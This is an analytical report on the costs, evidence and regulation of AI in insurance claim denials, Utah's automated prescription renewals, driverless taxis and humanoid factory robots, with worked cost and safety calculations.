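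According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), these insurers made nearly 50 million prior approval decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. About 307,000 denials were therefore overturned, which is fewer than one in ten.

The 80% success rate on appeal is a poor estimate of how many of the other 2.8 million denials were wrong, because people probably appeal when their case is strong. But even if only 20% of the unchallenged denials were wrong, about 560,000 patients would have lost care they were entitled to, nearly twice as many as won on appeal. The figures cover decisions made with and without AI.

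The best-known case about AI denials concerns nH Predict, a program made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought for roughly $2.5 billion. The program predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

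Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023. They allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and about 1.8 reversals. The plaintiffs present the 90% as the program's error rate, and social media posts have repeated the figure, but the appeals provide almost no information about the other 998 denials. Appeals would also put little pressure on the insurer, which would keep the savings from more than 99.8% of its denials, whether or not they were correct.

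UnitedHealth maintains that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions. This could be true in a narrow sense, since the program does not itself cut off payment. But Potter, a longtime critic of the insurance industry, cites naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Employees who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, though staff had more room in individual cases if the target applied to the average over many patients. Either way, employees are a weak check on the program if they can be punished for departing from its predictions.

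The remaining claims against UnitedHealth are mostly about a promise in its contracts that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over a broad set of documents about its AI and claims processes, as ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* explains. By August, the two sides were arguing over whether members could recover part of their premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

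The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). That is more than five years after Lokken lost his coverage. No court has yet decided whether the program caused wrongful denials.

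### Rules that require a person

Regulators responded by requiring human review. A federal rule that took effect for 2024 requires a physician or another suitable professional to review Medicare Advantage denials based on medical need. Medicare officials have since clarified that a program's predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care. A California law in force since January 2025 bars AI from denying care on medical grounds and reserves that decision for a licensed professional. Arizona and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

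A second lawsuit shows how an insurer might satisfy such rules without much review. Cigna is defending a case over PxDx, a system that, according to the complaint, let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. At an assumed $150 an hour, ten minutes of a doctor's time costs $25, and one second costs about 4 cents. A rule that requires only a doctor's signature would allow the one-second review. An auditor would need to know how long reviews take and how often doctors overrule the program.

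Traditional, government-run Medicare began testing AI for prior approvals in January 2026. It had made fewer than 400,000 such decisions in 2023, because it required approval for only a few services. The six-year trial, called WISeR, runs in six states and covers services that Medicare considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes. Private companies screen requests with AI, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment.

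Medicare pays the companies in its WISeR program a share of the spending they avert, so they gain from denials, as Medicare Advantage insurers do. Their pay also depends on quality measures, and providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, if a doctor has the time. WISeR included human review from the start, whereas the federal rule requiring it in Medicare Advantage came after insurers had adopted AI tools.

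### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic's pilot in Utah goes further than any of these tools, because an AI system would eventually authorise treatment without a person approving each case. Utah and the company signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, and the service opened in January. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more.

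A patient confirms their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If the answers meet its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

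The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes vitamins and allergy pills, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. These three drugs have little potential for abuse, but a missed drug interaction could cause serious bleeding or a dangerous heart rhythm.

Doctors step back as the number of patients grows:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review in the agreement |
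|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second phase calls for reviews of a 10% sample of cases. For 1,000 patients with one renewal each, that would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000.

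Even the full schedule could miss rare serious errors. If doctors found none among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.24%. A service that handled 100,000 renewals a year at that rate would make 240 serious errors. Human doctors make mistakes on renewals too, so the service's error rate should be compared with theirs, which the pilot's published results do not include.

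After five months, the system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. A second doctor reviewed those and approved most of them, raising the agreement rate to 97%. The system would therefore have renewed about two in every 100 requests without either doctor's support. Doctors thought 31% of the cases it sent to a doctor did not need one.

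The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the number of cases was small. The second doctor saw only disagreements, so this check could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Utah has since begun an independent evaluation, removed one drug from the list and tightened its requirements on patient records, according to the state's *Healthcare AI*. No serious incidents had been reported after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. At that stage, a doctor still had to authorise every renewal, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

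Before launch, the main published evidence was a company study of 500 urgent-care visits. Doctronic's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the doctor's in 99.2%. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study, which tested diagnosis rather than prescription renewals.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot programme, warning that patients who refill prescriptions without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's head told the Associated Press that members had learned of the programme from the news. Five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme at the time, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

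Doctronic replies that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the system should be compared with a quick signature in a busy clinic, and its questions may be an improvement. The board's objection is strongest for patients who would otherwise have seen a doctor and weaker for those who would have run out of pills. Running out is a real problem in the state, where all but five counties have at least some areas without enough primary care doctors.

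### Who pays if a renewal goes wrong

Utah agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on prescriptions the system renews. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state agencies involved. The company says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, told Marketplace that courts have not settled whether the company would have the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor. She also found the contract unclear on this point in a separate commentary, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

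Insurance helps only if it covers enough of the harm and the patient can prove the cause. Proof can be difficult because a patient whose blood thinner should have been stopped may have a stroke or a bleed for many other reasons. Private harm could therefore be well below social harm even with insurance.

### The FDA's line and an approved system

The Cures Act also exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, provided it does not analyse medical images or signals and it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendation. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. It now intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. This lowers approval costs for products that keep a doctor formally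 in charge, but it relies on the doctor to check the recommendation before agreeing with it.

A chatbot that serves patients directly does not fit this exemption. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous eye-screening system now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. In the trial behind the decision, Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes in ten primary care clinics. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the others. The system's maker carries malpractice insurance for its errors.

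Clinics were slow to adopt AI eye screening. Wu and colleagues searched a large database of US insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found about 15,000 for AI eye screening, compared with about 67,000 for an AI analysis of heart scans. Medicare pays well over ten times as much for the heart analysis, although a doctor still interprets it. At about $45 a test, a clinic that screens 300 patients a year takes in $13,500, which must cover the camera, software and staff time, so the test was not an attractive purchase despite its approval and good evidence.

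### Profit, approval or checking?

| Use | Main evidence or safeguard | Before or after deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Note-taking tools | Randomised trial | After large rollouts |
| Coding and billing | Insurers' ordinary audits | Mostly after payment |
| nH Predict | Federal rule on human review, 2024 | After the denials in the lawsuit |
| WISeR | Clinician must make refusals | At launch, with evidence of accuracy to follow |
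| Doctronic | Doctors approve every renewal in phase one | Before autonomous renewals |
| Eye screening | Trial with 900 people | Before |

Ease of checking is a good explanation for AI adoption in note-taking but not in insurance review. Wrong denials are hard to detect and few patients challenge them, yet insurers adopted prediction tools early because the tools save them money and insurers bear little of the harm. AI eye screening, by contrast, spread slowly where the return was low, even though its accuracy had been established in advance.

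Approval rules best explain why autonomous AI came late to prescribing. Renewals are frequent and routine, so automating them offered a commercial return well before 2026, but the law reserved the decision for licensed professionals. Companies came forward quickly once Utah offered a way around that restriction. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by October the state had added three pilots that could eventually operate without human review and was asking its medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

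## Driverless taxis

Investors put $147.4 billion into mobility and autonomous vehicles between 2012 and 2022, according to the OECD, but few people could ride in a driverless car until the end of that period. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year, according to company figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). In 2024 they drove more than 39 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

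### What a ride costs without a driver

The return on driverless taxis comes from removing the driver, the largest cost of a taxi ride. Waymo does not publish its cost per mile, so the example below combines assumed prices with Californian usage data for the third quarter of 2026 from *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The average ride was 4.25 miles, but the cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride because they had no rider for 47.9% of their miles. They stopped for help from remote staff about four times per 100 rides.

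In the example, a driver costs $25 an hour and completes two rides an hour. An ordinary car costs $30,000, a driverless one costs $100,000, and both last 300,000 miles. Energy, cleaning, repairs and insurance cost 40 cents a mile. Each request for remote help takes five minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour.

| Cost per ride | Ordinary taxi | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | $12.50 | None |
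| Car | $0.82 | $2.72 |
| Energy, cleaning, repairs, insurance | $3.26 | $3.26 |
| Remote help | None | $0.10 |
| Total | $16.58 | $6.08 |
| Total per passenger mile | $3.90 | $1.43 |

A self-driving taxi company earns no return until it can remove the safety driver from its cars. In this example, a ride with a safety driver costs about $18.50, more than an ordinary taxi, so the company loses money on every test ride for years. A coding assistant, by contrast, could earn subscription revenue while programmers still checked each suggestion.

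The cost has probably fallen, but the estimates are rough. In 2019 Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez calculated in Harvard Business Review that a driverless taxi in San Francisco would cost between $1.58 and $6.01 a mile. The $1.43 above is just below that range, but it leaves out software development, maps, depots and remote staff waiting for a call.

Those fixed costs are why Waymo is expanding so quickly. At September's pace of 357,000 rides a week, a saving of $10.50 a ride would total about $195 million a year in California. That is less than the $350 million a year in interest that Waymo would owe, at an assumed 7%, on the $5 billion it recently borrowed. The company plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an interim target of 8,000 by the end of this year (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000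 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

A larger fleet helps only if enough riders use it. In California the share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9% in one quarter, which adds about 16 cents to the cost of each passenger mile in the example. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that some cars may have been driving to prepare for service in new areas.

Waymo was open in 14 cities by early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and in 15 metropolitan areas by late October (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Bloomberg estimates that its largest fleets are in San Francisco, with more than 1,200 cars, and Los Angeles, with more than 900 (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*).

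### Who gives permission

A driverless taxi crash usually leaves witnesses, a police report and a vehicle with the operator's name on it, whereas a wrongly refused insurance claim may never come to light. The operator risks paying damages, and in some places an agency can also withdraw the operator's permission to drive.

US states decide which companies may operate driverless taxis. California has the most demanding system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and the California Public Utilities Commission must also approve passenger service. Arizona mainly asks companies to certify that their vehicles meet its conditions. Texas required no state permit for driverless taxis until a 2025 law introduced one from 2026.

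The federal government does not license driverless taxi services. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that happen while automation is in use or within 30 seconds afterward.

At first, NHTSA's order required companies to report almost any physical contact. In June 2025 the agency raised the threshold closer to the point at which human drivers must call the police. Companies must report serious crashes whoever caused them. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 report in which a speeding SUV crossed three lanes of traffic and hit a Waymo head-on.

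In China, cities have taken the lead in regulating driverless cars. Shenzhen's rules, in force since August 2022, allow driverless cars in areas the city approves, and Beijing's regulation followed in April 2025. Companies usually start with a safety driver, then keep a staff member elsewhere in the car, and finally operate with no staff on board.

European regulators approve the vehicle and its operating area separately. EU rules from 2022 created a way to approve fully automated vehicles but capped approvals at 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, far too few for a fleet like the one Waymo plans. Germany's 2021 law also requires approval of each operating area and a human supervisor who can switch the vehicle off remotely. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how its car drives, but the government doesn't plan to bring the full system into force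 until the second half of 2027.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

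Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met regulators. According to a review that Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, they played a video of the whole event but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and because the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. It then cut about a quarter of its staff.

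In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay small fines: $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over the false report, and $112,500 to the utilities commission. That December, General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

Unlike the insurer in the earlier example, Cruise lost far more from its error than a court would have awarded the severely injured pedestrian, because it lost its permit. A driverless taxi company therefore has a strong reason to avoid crashes, but also a reason to play them down when they happen, so permits need to come with compulsory crash reports. Cruise lost its permit partly because officials found out what its first account had left out.

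General Motors might have ended its driverless taxi service anyway, since it was losing money. Waymo faced the same rules in the same city and kept growing.

### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. It calculates its own rate by dividing the crashes it reports under the federal order by the miles its cars drove with no human driver, which totalled 271.3 million in five areas by June 2026. It calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police.

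| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of the first 7.1 million miles that had already found an 80% reduction in injury crashes. The reduction has therefore held up as the service has grown.

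Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, which would mean roughly three deaths over Waymo's total distance. A death can also involve a Waymo that did not cause it. In Dallas in August, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

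Waymo chose the method and employs most of the researchers, so an independent check matters. Teoh and colleagues at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the reports of every crash between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million. Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, or 4.1 per million, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each judgement, and all three discussed the cases where they differed. The judgements were still subjective, and the comparison relies on mileage that Waymo reported.

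IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so a single crash could have changed the result substantially.

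The San Francisco results are harder to explain. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while IIHS reports 35% fewer crashes. The two studies count different crashes and compare Waymo with different drivers. IIHS used the whole urban area, including its quieter parts, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars operate. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, but the size of the estimated benefit evidently depends on it.

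Both studies compare Waymo with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Sober professionals would be a tougher standard, but nobody publishes good crash rates for taxi drivers. Waymo's cars also drove nearly half their recent miles in California without a rider, so there was nobody inside to injure. This cannot explain the whole gap, because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and the reduction in airbag crashes was just as large.

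Insurance claims are another check, since insurers consider who was at fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re did that research with Waymo.

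The combined evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers do on the city streets where they operate, but it is weak evidence of how safe they are on freeways or in snow. Waymo paused freeway driving for more than two months this year and resumed it at the end of July.

### The school buses

Driverless taxis can repeatedly drive dangerously and still have a low crash rate. In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour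 des infractions* (2026).

*Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its software on November 17, 2025, and in December filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The fault could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then drive past it. Waymo reported no collisions.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. Both accounts could be true if a later update solved the problem, or if police and schools have caught fewer cases.

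A fault in a driverless fleet's shared software can appear in thousands of cars at once, whereas a careless human driver endangers the children on one route. A good update can also repair all the cars overnight, provided someone checks that it worked.

### Tesla's different approach

Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, 2025, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis*). It later removed the observers from some cars. On September 3, 2026, it started carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, so nobody on board can take over (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). NHTSA, the US safety regulator, is examining how Tesla certified the car (Gastelu, 2026, *NHTSA Opens Tesla Cybercab Safety Examination*).

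Tesla relies on cameras and leaves out the laser sensors that Waymo uses, which makes its cars cheaper. At its target price of under $30,000, a Cybercab would cost about 10 cents a mile over 300,000 miles, compared with 33 cents for the car in the example above. The commercial case is good if the cheaper car is equally safe, but Tesla has published too little for outsiders to judge whether it is.

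In July Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, average human drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and about 29% of the time they would have none. Even a perfect record would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and it is unclear what Tesla considers notable. The same month, Tesla's filings with NHTSA included four more crashes, one of them with a remote operator in control (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*).

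The Cybercab crashed eight times in its first two months, by Electrek's count (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Waymo's Californian cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles last quarter, counting even the lightest contact. To match that rate, the Cybercabs would have to have driven at least 1.3 million miles, more than three times what Tesla's whole unsupervised fleet had covered by July. They may have been unlucky, or other drivers may have hit them. Without the Cybercabs' mileage, nobody outside Tesla can calculate their crash rate.

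### Did permits hold back a safe service?

| Safeguard | Start | Before or after driverless use? |
|---|---|---|
| California's crash reports from companies testing cars | 2014 | Before |
| California's permits for driverless taxis | Before paid rides began | Before |
| Federal crash reporting | 2021 | After Waymo's Phoenix launch, before large-scale use |
| Waymo's software fix for school buses | November 2025 | After the violations |
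| Texas' state authorization | 2026 | After Tesla's launch |

If Waymo's figures are right, its cars prevent about three injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of average human drivers, so a permit delay that kept them from driving 10 million of those miles would have led to about 31 more injury crashes.

But the technology and its cost seem to have been the main obstacles to driverless taxis, with permits a smaller one. Arizona demanded little, yet Waymo took four years to go from 74,000 driverless miles a year in Phoenix to 20.9 million. In San Francisco, under much stricter rules, it went from 70,000 to 13.5 million in two years. This does not show that strict rules speed things up, because Waymo had better technology by the time it reached California.

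Granting permission in stages also makes sense because evidence about injuries builds up faster than evidence about deaths. At the human crash rate in Waymo's comparison, two million miles would produce seven or eight injury crashes, so a small fleet can show fairly soon whether it is much safer than average drivers. Waiting for the same proof about deaths would have taken hundreds of millions of miles, which only a large fleet can drive.

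Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Waymo benefits from this because its safety record is good. A company with a poor record has good reason to withhold its mileage, so voluntary disclosure fails where it matters most. California's utilities commission already collects both mileage and collision data from driverless taxi services. A similar federal rule would cost companies almost nothing, since they need to track mileage to maintain their cars.

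## Factory, warehouse and humanoid robots

Factories have used robots since 1961, when General Motors installed a mechanical arm called Unimate to handle hot metal parts. Most industrial robots, often working behind a fence, still repeat movements that an engineer programmed, so they are automated but don't choose their own actions. Newer AI models can control a robot using camera images and plain-language instructions. Investors hope these models will let robots do work that varies too much to program in advance. Many are backing humanoids, which have two arms and usually two legs, because these robots could fit into workplaces built for people.

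### Where the money and the machines are

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and now have 5 million in operation, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. The federation counts warehouse robots separately, as professional service robots. The research firm Omdia has estimated humanoid shipments.

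| Machine | Units in 2025 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | Over 600,000 | Installed in factories |
| Transport and logistics robots | 117,000 | Shipped to businesses, including warehouses |
| Humanoids | About 13,000 | Shipped for any purpose, including research |

Venture capitalists favour humanoids, the smallest of these groups. Robotics start-ups raised about $13 billion in 2021, $8 billion in 2024 and $14 billion in 2025, by Crunchbase's count. These totals do not separate humanoids from other robots, but some of the largest recent rounds went to humanoid makers.

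| Company | Date | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure (US) | February 2024 | $675 million | $2.6 billion |
| Figure (US) | September 2025 | Over $1 billion | $39 billion |
| Apptronik (US) | February 2026 | $520 million | About $5 billion |
| Agile Robots (Germany) | November 2026 | $500 million | $8.5 billion |

The source for the last funding round is a headline in Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Agile Robots also sells robot arms, so not all of its funding is for humanoids.

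The world's annual spending on industrial robots has reached a record $16.7 billion, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026). Investors valued Figure at more than twice that amount. Omdia estimates that Figure shipped about 150 humanoids in 2025.

Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million in 2012 because it could use the robots in its own warehouses and measure the savings. By mid-2025, Amazon had deployed a million robots. Investors in the humanoid robot maker Figure, like the early backers of driverless cars, are instead paying for work that the machines mostly can't do yet.

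### Orders, pilots and paid work

Announcements about humanoids often mix together orders, trials and working machines. The Chinese maker UBTech reported orders worth about 1.3 billion yuan ($180 million) in 2025, but an order shows only that a customer expects the robot to be useful. Even shipment figures overstate how many humanoids work in factories, because universities, entertainers and companies that collect training data also buy them.

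One of the first paid jobs for a humanoid robot began in June 2024, when the logistics company GXO started using Agility Robotics' Digit to move plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia. By November 2025, Agility reported that Digit had moved 100,000 bins, or about 280 per working day. A person could probably move that many in a few hours.

Figure's robots worked at BMW's plant in South Carolina for 11 months, lifting sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture. Figure reported that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of operation, which is fewer hours than one person working full time would put in over 11 months. It retired the robots in November 2025.

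The Mercedes-Benz project is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof of concept in which Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids sorted metal brackets on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. One AI model tracked the overall job, and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. The robots picked loose brackets from a bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

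### What the machines can do

The robots at Mercedes-Benz succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网 notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, their duration or the speed of the line. The true rate could be as low as 86% if the robots succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, but would probably be at least 94% if they succeeded in 480 of 500.

The meaning of the 96% also depends on what counts as one attempt. If it applies to each bracket, a set of ten would be complete and correct only about two thirds of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says that performance fell very little when the robots moved to the real line, as 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. That is encouraging because robots often do worse outside the laboratory, but Apptronik sells the robot and has an interest in reporting good results.

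Other tasks are much harder for the same model. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives these results:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid with 29 joints. The model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

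OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra never failed at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, adding on an abacus or playing a melody on a toy piano. But all the models tested put a total of only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Astra's 61% average therefore describes few of the individual tasks, and a factory would care only about the success rate on the task it needed done.

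Progress has been very fast since August. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks and reports that in November the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of tasks, up from 25% in August and 17% a year before that. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also found that the robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

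### When would a robot pay for itself?

A robot pays for itself when the labour it saves, less the cost of correcting its failures and keeping it running, adds up to its price:

*payback in years = P / [H × w × (s − n × f × t) − M]*

*P* is the robot's price including installation, *H* is the number of hours it works a year, *w* is the hourly cost of a worker, and *s* is the hours of human work the robot replaces in each hour it works. The robot handles *n* parts an hour and fails on a share *f* of them, and each failure takes a worker *t* hours to fix. *M* is the yearly cost of maintenance, energy and computing.

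Suppose a bracket-sorting humanoid costs $100,000 to buy and $12,000 a year to maintain, while a worker costs $30 an hour. The robot works two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, at half a person's speed. It handles 120 parts an hour, close to the rate Figure reported at BMW, where a robot loaded three parts in 84 seconds.

At the 96% success rate from Mercedes-Benz, the robot fails 4.8 times an hour. If each failure takes a minute to fix, the robot saves 0.42 hours of labour per hour instead of 0.5. That labour is worth $50,400 a year, or $38,400 after upkeep, and the robot pays for itself in 2.6 years.

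| Failure rate | Payback if a fix takes 1 minute | Payback if a fix takes 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 4% | 2.6 years | 10.4 years |
| 10% | 4.2 years | Never |
| 25% | Never | Never |

The failure rate matters less when mistakes are quick to fix. A camera or scale can easily detect a missing bracket, and a worker can add it in seconds. A wrong bracket that reaches a welded car body could take hours to replace. Bracket sorting is therefore a sensible first job, for the same reason that refunds suit an AI agent better than insurance claims.

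The payback time also depends on labour costs. Eurostat put the average hourly labour cost in 2024 at €43.40 in Germany and €14.10 in Hungary, or about $47 and $15. With a 4% failure rate and one-minute fixes, the robot would pay for itself in 1.5 years in Sindelfingen, Germany, but would take more than seven years in Kecskemét, Hungary.

Payback depends most on how many hours the robot works. At the rate reported for Figure's robots at BMW, about 1,360 hours a year, payback would take about 19 years, even if one robot worked all those hours.

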